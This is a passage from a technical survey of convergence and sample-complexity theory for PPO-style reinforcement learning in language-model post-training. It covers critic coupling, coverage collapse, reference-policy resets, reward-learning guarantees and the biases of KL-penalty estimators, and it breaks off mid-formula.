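The critic is hard to analyze because it and the policy affect each other. Errors in the critic distort the advantages, and every change in the policy changes the values that the critic should predict. Both networks also train on the same stored responses, so their errors are not independent of the data. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these effects in one theorem.

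Their algorithm collects $B$ responses with the old policy and takes $K$ joint steps on them. At each step, it recomputes the advantages with the current critic, moves the policy along the clipped gradient, and moves the critic towards the returns that actually followed. The main assumptions are these:

- The expected reward is a smooth function of the parameters, and the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is never larger than a constant $G$.
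- Advantages are never larger than a constant $A$, and the algorithm does not normalise them.
- The critic can represent the true values exactly, and its best parameters change gradually as the policy changes.
- The average KL divergence between the old and current policies stays below a budget $\kappa$ throughout each batch.
- Every token has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in every context.

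The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the reward per token, and the critic's average error, over the whole run. Part of the bound shrinks as training continues. Another part, the error floor, remains however long the run lasts unless other settings change too:

$$F=G^2A^2\Big[\,16R^2 e_B+8\kappa\big(1+\sqrt H\big)^2+8\kappa\big(1+1/\varepsilon\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $R$ is an upper limit on the probability ratio. Su and colleagues set $R$ to $1/p_{\min}$ or to any smaller verifiable limit. The factor $e_B$ is the smaller of 1 and $S/(4B)$, where $S$ is the number of possible complete episodes.

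The first term comes from the finite batch. Repeated steps fit the policy and the critic to the responses in that batch, which may not represent what the policy usually generates. The second term comes from policy drift, because the text before each token still comes from the old policy. This mismatch grows with response length. The third term comes from the gradients that clipping removes. For a given KL budget, a narrower clipping range can exclude more tokens, so the term grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes it 3.4 times larger. Su and colleagues caution that this growth is a property of the upper bound, and that the actual bias may not follow it.

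A further factor of $1/(1-\chi)$ multiplies the whole bound. The coupling coefficient $\chi$ is proportional to the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's, and it must be below 1. If $\chi=0.8$, halving the policy's learning rate lowers $\chi$ to 0.2 and the factor from 5 to 1.25. If $\lambda=1$ in generalised advantage estimation, $\chi$ is zero because the critic acts only as a baseline and its errors cancel on average.

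To make the whole bound shrink, Su and colleagues keep $K$ fixed and choose the other settings according to the planned number of updates $T$:

| Setting | Scales as | Terms it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $T^{-3/5}$ | Remaining optimisation error, of order $T^{-2/5}$ |
| Critic learning rate | $T^{-2/5}$ | Critic noise, of order $T^{-2/5}$ |
| Ratio of the two rates | $T^{-1/5}$ | Movement of the critic's target, which depends on the square, $T^{-2/5}$ |
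| KL budget $\kappa$ | $T^{-2/5}$ | Policy drift and clipping |
| Batch size | $T^{2/5}$ | Finite-batch error |

All the terms then shrink at least as fast as $T^{-2/5}$. Reducing the squared gradient tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates and batches ten times as large, so it takes about 3,160 times as many fresh responses.

Su and colleagues mention RLHF as a motivating application but state that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO". Their experiments use problems with two and eight steps. In the eight-step problem, with 64 updates per batch, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times as large with a slow critic as with a fast one. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect. The experiments illustrate the mechanism but do not check the rate or the constants.

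### The constants for a language model

A run as long as InstructGPT's makes about 4,000 updates, and $4000^{-2/5}$ is 0.036. The bound would be informative if the constants were moderate, but for a language model they are enormous.

Token probabilities sum to one, so $p_{\min}$ is at most one divided by the vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens, $1/p_{\min}$ is at least 150,000 and its square is at least 22.5 billion. Real models' distributions are far from uniform, which makes $p_{\min}$ much smaller. In one of Qi and colleagues' RLHF runs, the 20 most probable tokens held 99.4 per cent of the probability. If the other tokens in a 150,000-token vocabulary share the remaining 0.6 per cent, the least likely has a probability of at most $4\times10^{-8}$, and $1/p_{\min}^2$ is at least $6\times10^{14}$.

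A smaller verified limit $R$ on the ratio would tighten the bound, but neither clipping nor an average KL budget provides one. Even $R=1$, which would mean that the policy never moves, would leave the bound too loose to be useful. The factor $e_B$ equals 1 unless the batch contains at least a quarter as many responses as there are possible episodes, and a vocabulary of 150,000 allows $150{,}000^{500}$ responses of 500 tokens. The finite-batch term at $R=1$ is therefore $16G^2A^2$, while the squared gradient cannot exceed $G^2A^2$ if $A$ also limits the true advantages.

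Su and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the number of possible episodes with a count of states and actions. They point out that this count can also grow exponentially when each state is a different prefix, as in text.

Policy drift alone can make the bound uninformative. With 500 tokens and a KL budget of 0.001, the second term of the floor is $4.4G^2A^2$, which the theorem multiplies by four to give $17.6G^2A^2$. The budget would have to be below 0.00006 to bring this under the trivial limit of $G^2A^2$. The clipping term is smaller, at $0.29G^2A^2$ for $\varepsilon=0.2$.

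### Which settings to tune together

Large constants do not make such theorems useless. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call their own constants "huge" and defend the results as a guide to the algorithm's structure. Their analysis treats PPO as gradient ascent that becomes less accurate the longer it reuses a batch. In the version with exact gradients, $C$ batches with $K$ steps each give

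$$\min\|\nabla\eta\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta}{C\,\alpha K}+\frac{q}{3}(\alpha K)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the initial shortfall in reward and $q$ is a constant that reflects how quickly reused gradients become inaccurate. The learning rate and the number of steps appear only as the product $\alpha K$. Halving one and doubling the other leaves the bound unchanged, as long as the learning rate stays below a limit set by the smoothness of the objective. The best value of the product falls with the cube root of $C$, so a run with eight times as many batches should move half as far on each.

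This is a practical reason to tune the two settings together. Raising the number of passes at a fixed learning rate also increases the movement per batch. Çağatan and colleagues' runs with verifiable rewards fit this account, since GRPO did well with four passes over each batch and collapsed with sixteen. They did not lower the learning rate to compensate, so the result does not isolate the cause.

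Döring and colleagues also prove a version of the result for sampled data that reshuffles the batch before each pass, as PPO implementations do. Its error bound has a floor that depends on the batch size and the critic's bias, and the bias term grows with the square of the episode's length. Their clipping is symmetric, however, so it drops a token whenever its ratio leaves the range, even when the gradient would bring the ratio back.

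In the closed-loop theorem, the clipping term depends on $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$, so a narrower clipping range calls for a smaller KL budget. The policy's learning rate also matters relative to the critic's, although Su and colleagues say that this does not support a universal rule, such as having the critic learn five to ten times faster. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the coupling, but for long responses $\lambda$ has to be very close to 1 to have much effect. With 500 tokens and no discounting, $\lambda=0.95$ gives almost the full coupling, and $\lambda=0.999$ reduces it to about 15 per cent. These relationships all come from upper bounds, so they suggest which settings to vary together, but the best values have to be found by experiment.

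### The assumptions in an RLHF run

| Assumption | Where it appears | What happens in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or realisable values | Huang and colleagues' tabular theorem needs exact advantages; the neural theorems and Su and colleagues need a critic that can represent the true values | The critic is a finite network with unknown error, and GRPO and RLOO have no critic |
| Smooth objective | Jin, Döring and Su, each with their colleagues | The smoothness constant of a large language model is unknown, so nobody can check the limit on the learning rate |
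| Minimum probabilities | Su and colleagues; the neural theorems need related limits on how much policies differ | Most of the vocabulary has a probability close to zero in any given context |
| No advantage normalisation | Su and colleagues | GRPO and REINFORCE++ normalise, as do many PPO implementations |
| Plain gradient steps | Jin, Döring and Su, each with their colleagues | Training usually uses Adam, an optimiser that adds momentum and rescales each parameter's step |
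| Fixed reward | All the theorems in this table | The reference penalty changes as the policy changes |
| Discount factor below 1 | Liu, Huang and Jin, each with their colleagues | The discount factor is almost always 1 |

Researchers could meet some of these conditions. They could switch off normalisation and replace Adam with plain gradient steps, although this would reduce performance somewhat. They could also easily impose a minimum probability by drawing 1 per cent of tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this guarantees a $p_{\min}$ of only about $7\times10^{-8}$, and a 500-token response would contain about five random tokens.

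## Guarantees for training that starts from a pretrained model

Post-training begins with a model that already answers many prompts well and aims to make those good answers common. General convergence theorems for PPO do not account for this head start. Some, such as the theorem by Liu, Cai and colleagues, assume a uniform starting policy. Others depend on the lowest probability that the policy gives to an optimal response at any point in training, which nobody knows in advance. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026), Audrey Huang, Nan Jiang and colleagues looked for algorithms whose resource requirements depend on the quality of the base model, the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts.

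As before, $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected reward without the reference penalty, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. $\Delta$ is how far the expected reward may fall below the best possible value.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

Let $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ that earn the highest possible reward. The coverage of a policy is

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right].$$

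If a policy gives an optimal response 1 per cent of the time, it needs 100 samples on average to produce one. Coverage averages this number over prompts, so lower values are better. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. For example, a policy has a coverage of 100 if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time on every prompt, or if it always succeeds on 99 per cent of prompts but needs 9,901 samples on average for each of the rest.

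Coverage determines how well best-of-N sampling works. Without any training, this method draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It misses the optimum with probability at most $C_{\text{base}}/N$, so with a coverage of 100, 2,000 responses are enough to keep the failure rate to at most 5 per cent. If every prompt has a success rate of 1 per cent, 299 responses are enough.

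Since plain sampling can find the best responses with this many samples, training should be able to do so with similar efficiency. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with $C_{\text{base}}$, $1/\Delta$ and the complexity of the policy class. Unlike training, which is done once, best-of-N has to draw a new set of samples for every prompt a user sends.

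This definition of coverage suits verifiable rewards better than RLHF. Many different solutions to a mathematics problem can earn a reward of 1, but a learned reward model gives almost every response a different score, so only one response may be optimal. If that response has 500 tokens and the base model gives each token a probability of one half, the coverage is $2^{500}$, about $3\times10^{150}$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that compares the trained policy with any chosen policy instead of one that achieves the maximum reward. This guarantee depends on how well the base model covers the chosen policy, so it is more relevant to RLHF.

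### Coverage collapse

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but PPO and related methods sample from the policy being trained, so they benefit from the base model's coverage only while the policy keeps it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy trained with REINFORCE can lose that coverage, even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise.

The example has one prompt and a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. The best response has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6. A runner-up has reward $1-3\Delta$ and starting probability 1/3. About $1/\Delta$ responses with reward 0 share the remaining probability of 1/2. Coverage is therefore 6, and best-of-N would find the best response within a few samples.

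REINFORCE moves each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. With $\Delta=0.01$, the average reward at the start is 0.49. The best response's logit rises at a rate of $\tfrac16\times0.51=0.085$ and the runner-up's at $\tfrac13\times0.48=0.16$, almost twice as fast, because the policy produces the runner-up twice as often. Each worthless response is so rare that its own logit hardly changes. These responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit grows, which also lowers the best response's probability. Expected reward rises throughout this phase while the best response becomes extremely rare. Its logit then receives almost no gradient, and training stalls.

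The theorem covers any learning rate $\alpha$ up to 0.2 and any KL penalty towards the base model. A run that gets within $\Delta$ of the optimum and stays there must first pass through a policy with a coverage above $\tfrac17e^{1/(4\sqrt\Delta)}$. It needs at least $e^{1/(4\sqrt\Delta)}/(630\,\alpha\sqrt\Delta)$ steps. Without a penalty, the minimum is $\tfrac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\Delta)}$. At $\alpha=0.2$ these formulas give:

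| Accepted shortfall $\Delta$ | Runner-up's reward | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 681 | $4\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | $6\times10^{10}$ | $9\times10^{269}$ |

The result is exponential, but it guarantees almost nothing at a shortfall of 1 per cent. The large numbers apply to the choice between two responses whose rewards differ by 0.3 per cent or less, which is often within the error of a learned reward model.

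The penalty towards the base model fails because it has to be weak. In this example, a run can end within $\Delta$ of the optimum only if $\beta$ is at most about $2.2\Delta$, or 0.022 for a shortfall of 0.01. The KL divergence also averages over the responses that the trained policy produces, so it rises only a little when the policy stops producing one of them. Dropping the best response completely and rescaling the others gives a divergence of $\log(6/5)=0.18$, which at $\beta=0.022$ is a penalty of 0.004 in units of reward. The penalty pulls the policy back noticeably only once the best response has become exponentially rare.

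Coverage also determines whether a small gradient implies that the policy is near-optimal. In proofs for policies of this type, the shortfall is at most a constant times the size of the gradient times the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi$, where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. A stationary point is therefore close to optimal when coverage is good, but it can be far from optimal if the policy has collapsed.

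### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy is to use a strong penalty and move the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call the scheme approximate policy mirror descent. At the start of each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ becomes the reference, and the round then trains towards

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each round makes only a limited change, but the changes accumulate. Suppose that every round reaches its target exactly, and let $\Delta_t(x)$ be the shortfall of $\pi_t$ on prompt $x$. The update multiplies the probability of the optimal responses by $e^{r^*/\beta}$, where $r^*$ is their reward, and then divides by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under $\pi_t$. The logarithm of that average is at most the new policy's expected reward divided by $\beta$, so

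$$\log\pi_{t+1}(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)-\log\pi_t(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta_{t+1}(x)}{\beta}.$$

The optimal responses therefore never become less likely. Their log probability starts at its value under the base model and cannot rise above zero, which limits the sum of all the shortfalls. The shortfall also never grows from one round to the next, so the last one is no larger than the average. After $T$ rounds, averaging over prompts gives

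$$\eta^*-\eta(\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{\beta\log C_{\text{base}}}{T},$$

where $\eta^*$ is the highest possible expected reward. The logarithm shows how much a good start is worth. For a base model with a coverage of 100 it is 4.6. A uniform policy over responses of 500 tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000 and one optimal response, would have a value of about 5,960.

Real training only approximates each target. The main theorem allows for this if the KL divergence from $\pi_{t+1}$ to its exact target is at most

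$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

in every round. The final shortfall is then at most $\beta\log(2C_{\text{base}})/T$. On most prompts, every policy in the run also produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model does.

With a coverage of 100, $\beta=1$ and a target shortfall of 0.05, the number of rounds is $\log(200)/0.05$, which rounds up to 106. The permitted KL error is $1/(64\times100\times106^2\times5.66)$, or about 2.5 billionths. At this error, the policy and its target differ by at most 0.000035 in total variation. For comparison, if rewards are 0 or 1 and the base model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the first exact round raises its success rate to 2.7 per cent. That change has a KL divergence of 0.0097, about four million times the permitted error. The guarantee about optimal responses covers at least 79 per cent of prompts.

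The table shows how these numbers change with coverage, again with $\beta=1$ and a shortfall of 0.05. The last column gives how many responses best-of-N needs to keep its failure rate below 5 per cent.

| Coverage of the base model | Rounds | Permitted KL error per round | Best-of-N responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | $8.5\times10^{-8}$ | 200 |
| 100 | 106 | $2.5\times10^{-9}$ | 2,000 |
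| 10,000 | 199 | $6.3\times10^{-12}$ | 200,000 |

The number of rounds in the theorem is conservative. With rewards of 0 or 1, each exact round at $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of success by $e$, so eight rounds raise the success rate from 1 per cent to 97 per cent. The theorem uses a larger number to cover cases in which some responses are nearly as good as the best one.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference on a milder version of their example, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a starting coverage of 16. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. All runs used exact gradients, and they designed the example to provoke a collapse.

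More frequent resets of the reference policy do not always help. The KL divergence has zero gradient at the reference policy, so the penalty has no effect if training takes only one step between resets. The method is then REINFORCE without a penalty, and the lower bound applies to it. Training runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, so a run that resets the reference with every new batch may take too few steps between resets for the penalty to have an effect.

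### PPO-NoClip and PPO-Lite

Huang, Jiang and colleagues apply the scheme to two simplified versions of PPO, which separate the effect of the penalty from that of clipping. PPO-NoClip draws $N$ responses from $\pi_t$ and takes several gradient steps on them, following

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,\big(r_i-\beta\log\rho_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability ratio between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_t$ for the whole response $y_i$. The policy $\pi_t$ both generated the data and serves as the reference, so the two limits on how far the policy can move are both relative to $\pi_t$, whereas in standard PPO they are relative to different policies.

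The guarantee for PPO-NoClip assumes a softmax linear policy. Each response has $d$ fixed features, as if they came from a frozen network, and training adjusts one weight per feature. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features, and the true reward must also be a weighted sum of these features. Let $B$ be the largest feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector, so that no reward exceeds $B$. With $\beta=B$, PPO-NoClip gets within $\Delta$ of the optimum in on the order of $C_{\text{base}}B^3/\Delta^3$ steps and needs about $d$ times as many samples as steps. Both bounds omit constants and logarithms.

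Those omissions are large. In the worked example with $B=1$, the formula gives 800,000 steps. However, the number of steps in each round grows in proportion to the inverse of the permitted KL error, and that inverse is about 400 million here. Over 106 rounds, the total is 43 billion steps, excluding the constants of the inner loop.

In the proof, the penalty keeps the policy close enough to both the reference and the round's target that the objective behaves almost like a concave function, which gradient ascent can climb without stalling. The policy need not be very close, since the proof only keeps the ratios below $e^8$, or about 3,000. This limit does not grow as the target shortfall shrinks, whereas coverage under a fixed reference can deteriorate exponentially. The argument also works if the algorithm draws fresh responses at every step, so the benefit of the reference does not depend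 on reusing batches.

PPO-Lite adds clipping, which caps the probability ratios. For general networks, a penalty isn't guaranteed to keep these ratios small throughout training, and large ratios make the estimates from a batch unreliable. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.001 under $\pi_t$ and 0.1 under the policy being evaluated, a ratio of 100. A batch of 100 responses usually doesn't contain this response, but when it does, the response gets a weight of 100. It contributes $0.001\times100^2=10$ to the average squared ratio. Capping the ratio at 7.4 reduces this contribution to 0.055.

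The theorem for PPO-Lite uses this to bound the number of samples needed. The required batch size depends on the clipping range, not on how large the ratios become in training. The minimum in PPO's objective leaves the ratio uncapped when a badly scored response has become more likely, so the proof uses the KL penalty as well as clipping to control the error. The proof also assumes that the policy class contains every round's exact target and that the inner loop nearly optimises the clipped objective, without specifying how. The theorem therefore bounds the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse the steps only in the linear case, where clipping never takes effect.

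This theory requires the penalty even with clipping, because the penalty defines each round's target and determines how hard that target is to reach. Clipping only limits the amount of data needed to reach it. It is not known whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse, so the theorem does not support methods such as DAPO that drop the penalty.

The theory also links the clipping range to $\beta$. PPO-Lite clips ratios to the range from $e^{-2R/\beta}$ to $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. This is the narrowest range guaranteed to leave the exact target unclipped. With $\beta=R$, it runs from 0.14 to 7.4. An upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a $\beta$ about eleven times the largest reward. These limits apply to whole responses, so they are tighter than they look. In a 500-token response, the ratio passes 7.4 if the probability of every token rises by about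 0.4 per cent.

### What the theorems leave out

PPO-NoClip and PPO-Lite use the raw reward, without a critic or normalised advantages. With clipping, subtracting a baseline from the reward can change the average gradient. For example, a response with a reward of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.8 has a negative advantage, so PPO applies the lower clipping limit instead of the upper one. The guarantee for PPO-Lite therefore does not apply directly to PPO or GRPO. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also treat each response as a single action and use full-batch gradient ascent instead of Adam.

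For RLHF, the most important assumption is that the algorithm observes a known, bounded reward and should maximise it. Repeatedly resetting the reference relaxes the limit that a fixed reference places on the final policy. For example, 106 exact rounds at $\beta=1$ have the same solution as one round at $\beta=1/106$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, made the same point about earlier methods that use the previous round's policy as the reference. Because the small updates add up, those methods in effect optimise the reward without a penalty. People usually want this with a verifiable reward, but a learned reward contains errors that the policy can exploit.

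### Reference resets in practice

Several training recipes were already resetting the reference before this theory existed. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath did so whenever it retrained its reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL used periodic resets. Other researchers let the reference follow a moving average of the policy. Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in 2025. They reported that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates, so they reset the reference.

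NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such resets in detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with verifiable rewards for mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, using GRPO with DAPO's separate clipping limits and a reference penalty of 0.0001. When validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state.

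Training consisted of eight consecutive runs. The first ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. The second began with a reset but otherwise kept the same set-up, and the scores improved again. Later runs also changed the data, added a penalty for responses that did not end properly, or raised the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32. The second run is therefore the clearest evidence for resets, although the new optimiser state may also have contributed to the improvement.

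NVIDIA's runs only partly match the theory. PPO-NoClip resets the reference after every batch and uses a $\beta$ as large as the largest possible reward. In NVIDIA's runs, the rewards reached about 1, so the penalty was about 10,000 times weaker than PPO-NoClip's would be, and the team reset the reference only a few times. With such a weak penalty, the exact optimum under a fixed reference would already place almost all its probability on the best responses. The theorem's reason for resetting, to combine a strong penalty with continued improvement, therefore hardly applies to these runs.

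*Scaling Up RL* gives the same reason for resets as ProRL, that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss. However, a KL term can dominate the value of the loss without dominating the update. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so at the first step on a batch, the reward part of the loss is close to zero no matter how large its gradient is.

### Guarantees that include learning the reward

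An older line of theory starts from human comparisons instead of a known reward. Xiong and colleagues assume that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is linear in $d$ known features. They measure success by the true reward minus the usual penalty for deviating from a fixed reference policy, so their guarantees concern what people prefer and not just a reward model's score.

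Their online algorithm alternates between fitting a reward and collecting new comparisons. In each round, one policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward. A second policy explores: it differs from the first where existing data say least about the reward, but only as far as the information gained justifies the distance. People then compare responses from the two. After roughly $d\log d$ rounds, at least one policy in the run is within $\Delta$ of the optimum. The number of comparisons is of order

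$$\frac{d^2}{\kappa^2\Delta^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}},$$

where $B$ limits the length of the reward's weight vector, and the features have length at most 1. The factor $\kappa$ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a reward difference of $B$. When one response is much better than another, people almost always choose it, so a comparison reveals little about the size of the difference. The factor $1/\kappa^2$ is 26 for $B=1$ and about 22,600 for $B=5$.

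Xiong and colleagues also analyze training on a fixed set of comparisons, where the algorithm subtracts a margin from the reward wherever the data leave it uncertain, an approach called pessimism. The trained policy can then perform as well as any policy whose typical responses are well covered by the data. Such coverage is hard to achieve in RLHF because PPO can move the policy to a KL divergence of more than 25 from its starting point. At a divergence of 25, the trained policy's responses are, in geometric mean, about 70 billion times as likely as they were under the starting model.

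These theorems assume a procedure that returns the exact optimum for any reward, so they don't cover how well PPO optimises. PPO can approximate this procedure, and it can optimise a pessimistic reward directly. The size of the margin must also be approximated, because neural networks have no exact formula for uncertainty. One workaround is to train five reward models and subtract the variance of their scores.

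Faster rates are possible because the penalty softens the effect of reward errors. The shortfall is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the penalised optimum, which for small reward errors grows with the square of the error. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, but the fitted reward puts them 0.1 apart. With $\beta=1$, the shortfall is 0.00125, and halving the error cuts it to a quarter. Squared errors typically shrink like one over the number of comparisons, so the comparisons needed can grow like $1/\Delta$ instead of $1/\Delta^2$. The advantage disappears when the error is large relative to $\beta$. With $\beta=0.02$, halving the same error reduces the shortfall only from 0.013 to 0.0085. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite later sample bounds for this penalised setting by Heyang Zhao and colleagues (2025), which depend on coverage. Huang, Jiang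 and colleagues also note that such analyses generally assume an exact optimiser or a limit on the fitting error, and so do not count gradient steps.

The theorem behind Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) belongs to the same family, with a reward for every token. It covers the idealised version of RTO, whose output $\hat\pi$ is an exact optimum for the estimated token rewards. Writing $J$ for the penalised true reward and $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it, Zhong and colleagues prove

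$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\varrho\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t}\lVert\phi(s_t,y_t)\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The vector $\phi(s_t,y_t)$ holds a token's features, and the matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes the feature differences in the comparisons. The norm is small for tokens the data cover well and large for others. $\varrho$ grows like $\sqrt d$. If the data cover the optimal policy's responses, the first term typically shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

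That condition is stricter for tokens than for responses. Each comparison is between two complete responses, so it gives information only about their total rewards. If two tokens always appear together, the data can determine the sum of their rewards but not the reward of each. The bound adds up the uncertainty of each token separately, so it can stay large even when the data predict the total accurately.

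The algorithm in the experiments differs from the proved one at almost every step:

| Step | Algorithm in the theorem | Algorithm in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Token reward | Linear function fitted to comparisons | Log ratio between a DPO model and the reference |
| Uncertainty | Subtracts a margin | No margin |
| Score for the whole response | None | Adds a separate one-billion-parameter reward model |
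| Policy | Exact optimum for the token reward | Repeated PPO updates |
| Responses used to train the policy | None, because the optimum is computed directly | Fresh samples from the current policy |

A perfect DPO model would close only part of this gap. Its log ratios would sum to the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, so the missing margin would no longer matter. But the extra reward model would still change the objective, and the theorem doesn't cover PPO updates, so it can't bound their error.

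## Which objective the modified losses optimise

Convergence theorems establish whether an algorithm reaches a given objective. A third kind of theory starts from the loss as programmed and identifies which function, if any, the updates maximise. That function can differ from the stated objective because automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients, treats sampled responses as fixed data, even though changing the policy's parameters also changes which responses it generates.

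### Two estimates of the KL penalty and two places to put them

The KL divergence in $J$ is a sum over every possible response, so implementations estimate it from the tokens they sample. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, the two usual estimates are

$$k_1=-\log u=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad k_3=u-\log u-1.$$

The names $k_1$ and $k_3$ come from a blog post by John Schulman, and GRPO's penalty uses $k_3$. Both average to the KL divergence when the current policy generates the tokens, because $u$ then averages 1. Practitioners often prefer $k_3$ because it usually varies less than $k_1$.

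An implementation can put either estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a plain number that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, like any other reward. PPO for RLHF traditionally uses $k_1$ this way. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself, as GRPO does with $k_3$.

For a whole response $y$ and an estimate $k$, the product rule gives the correct gradient:

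$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Putting the KL estimate in the loss produces only the first term of the KL gradient, and putting it in the reward produces only the second. Because the reference is fixed, $\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero under the policy, as a REINFORCE baseline term does. In the loss, $k_1$ therefore adds noise without penalising divergence from the reference. In the reward, it gives the full KL gradient on average, because the omitted first term is zero.

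This argument holds only when the responses come from the current policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that all four combinations are biased when the responses come from an older policy.

For $k_3$, the derivative is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The first part averages zero again, and multiplying by $u$ turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference:

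$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla k_3]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Placing $k_3$ in the loss penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Some papers call the former the reverse KL and others call it the forward KL. The gradients from placing $k_3$ in the loss and in the reward must sum to the correct gradient, $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so placing it in the reward gives $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$.

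Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and the current policy gives the first 80 per cent. The table shows the average gradient with respect to the log odds of the first response. A positive value means that minimising the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference. The last column shows the results when Shah and colleagues trained language models with each combination.

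| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.222 | The penalty in $J$ | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | No penalty, only noise | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | Pushes the policy away from the reference | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.300 | The penalty with its arguments swapped | Stable |

The value becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference. At a probability of 99 per cent, the ordinary KL divergence is 0.64 and the divergence with its arguments swapped is 1.61, so $k_3$ in the reward acts as a bonus of 0.98 for moving away. The bonus grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty.

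*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the penalty from $k_3$ in the loss is an accidental effect of the term $u-1$, which averages zero and is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the gradient from the loss by the same constant. When the constant is zero, $k_3$ becomes $k_1$ and the penalty disappears. A third estimate, $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, does not average to the KL divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single action.

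### What GRPO's penalty maximises

If we treat the whole response as one action, $k_3$ in the loss has a well-defined optimum, which differs from the optimum of $J$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda_x-r(x,y)},$$

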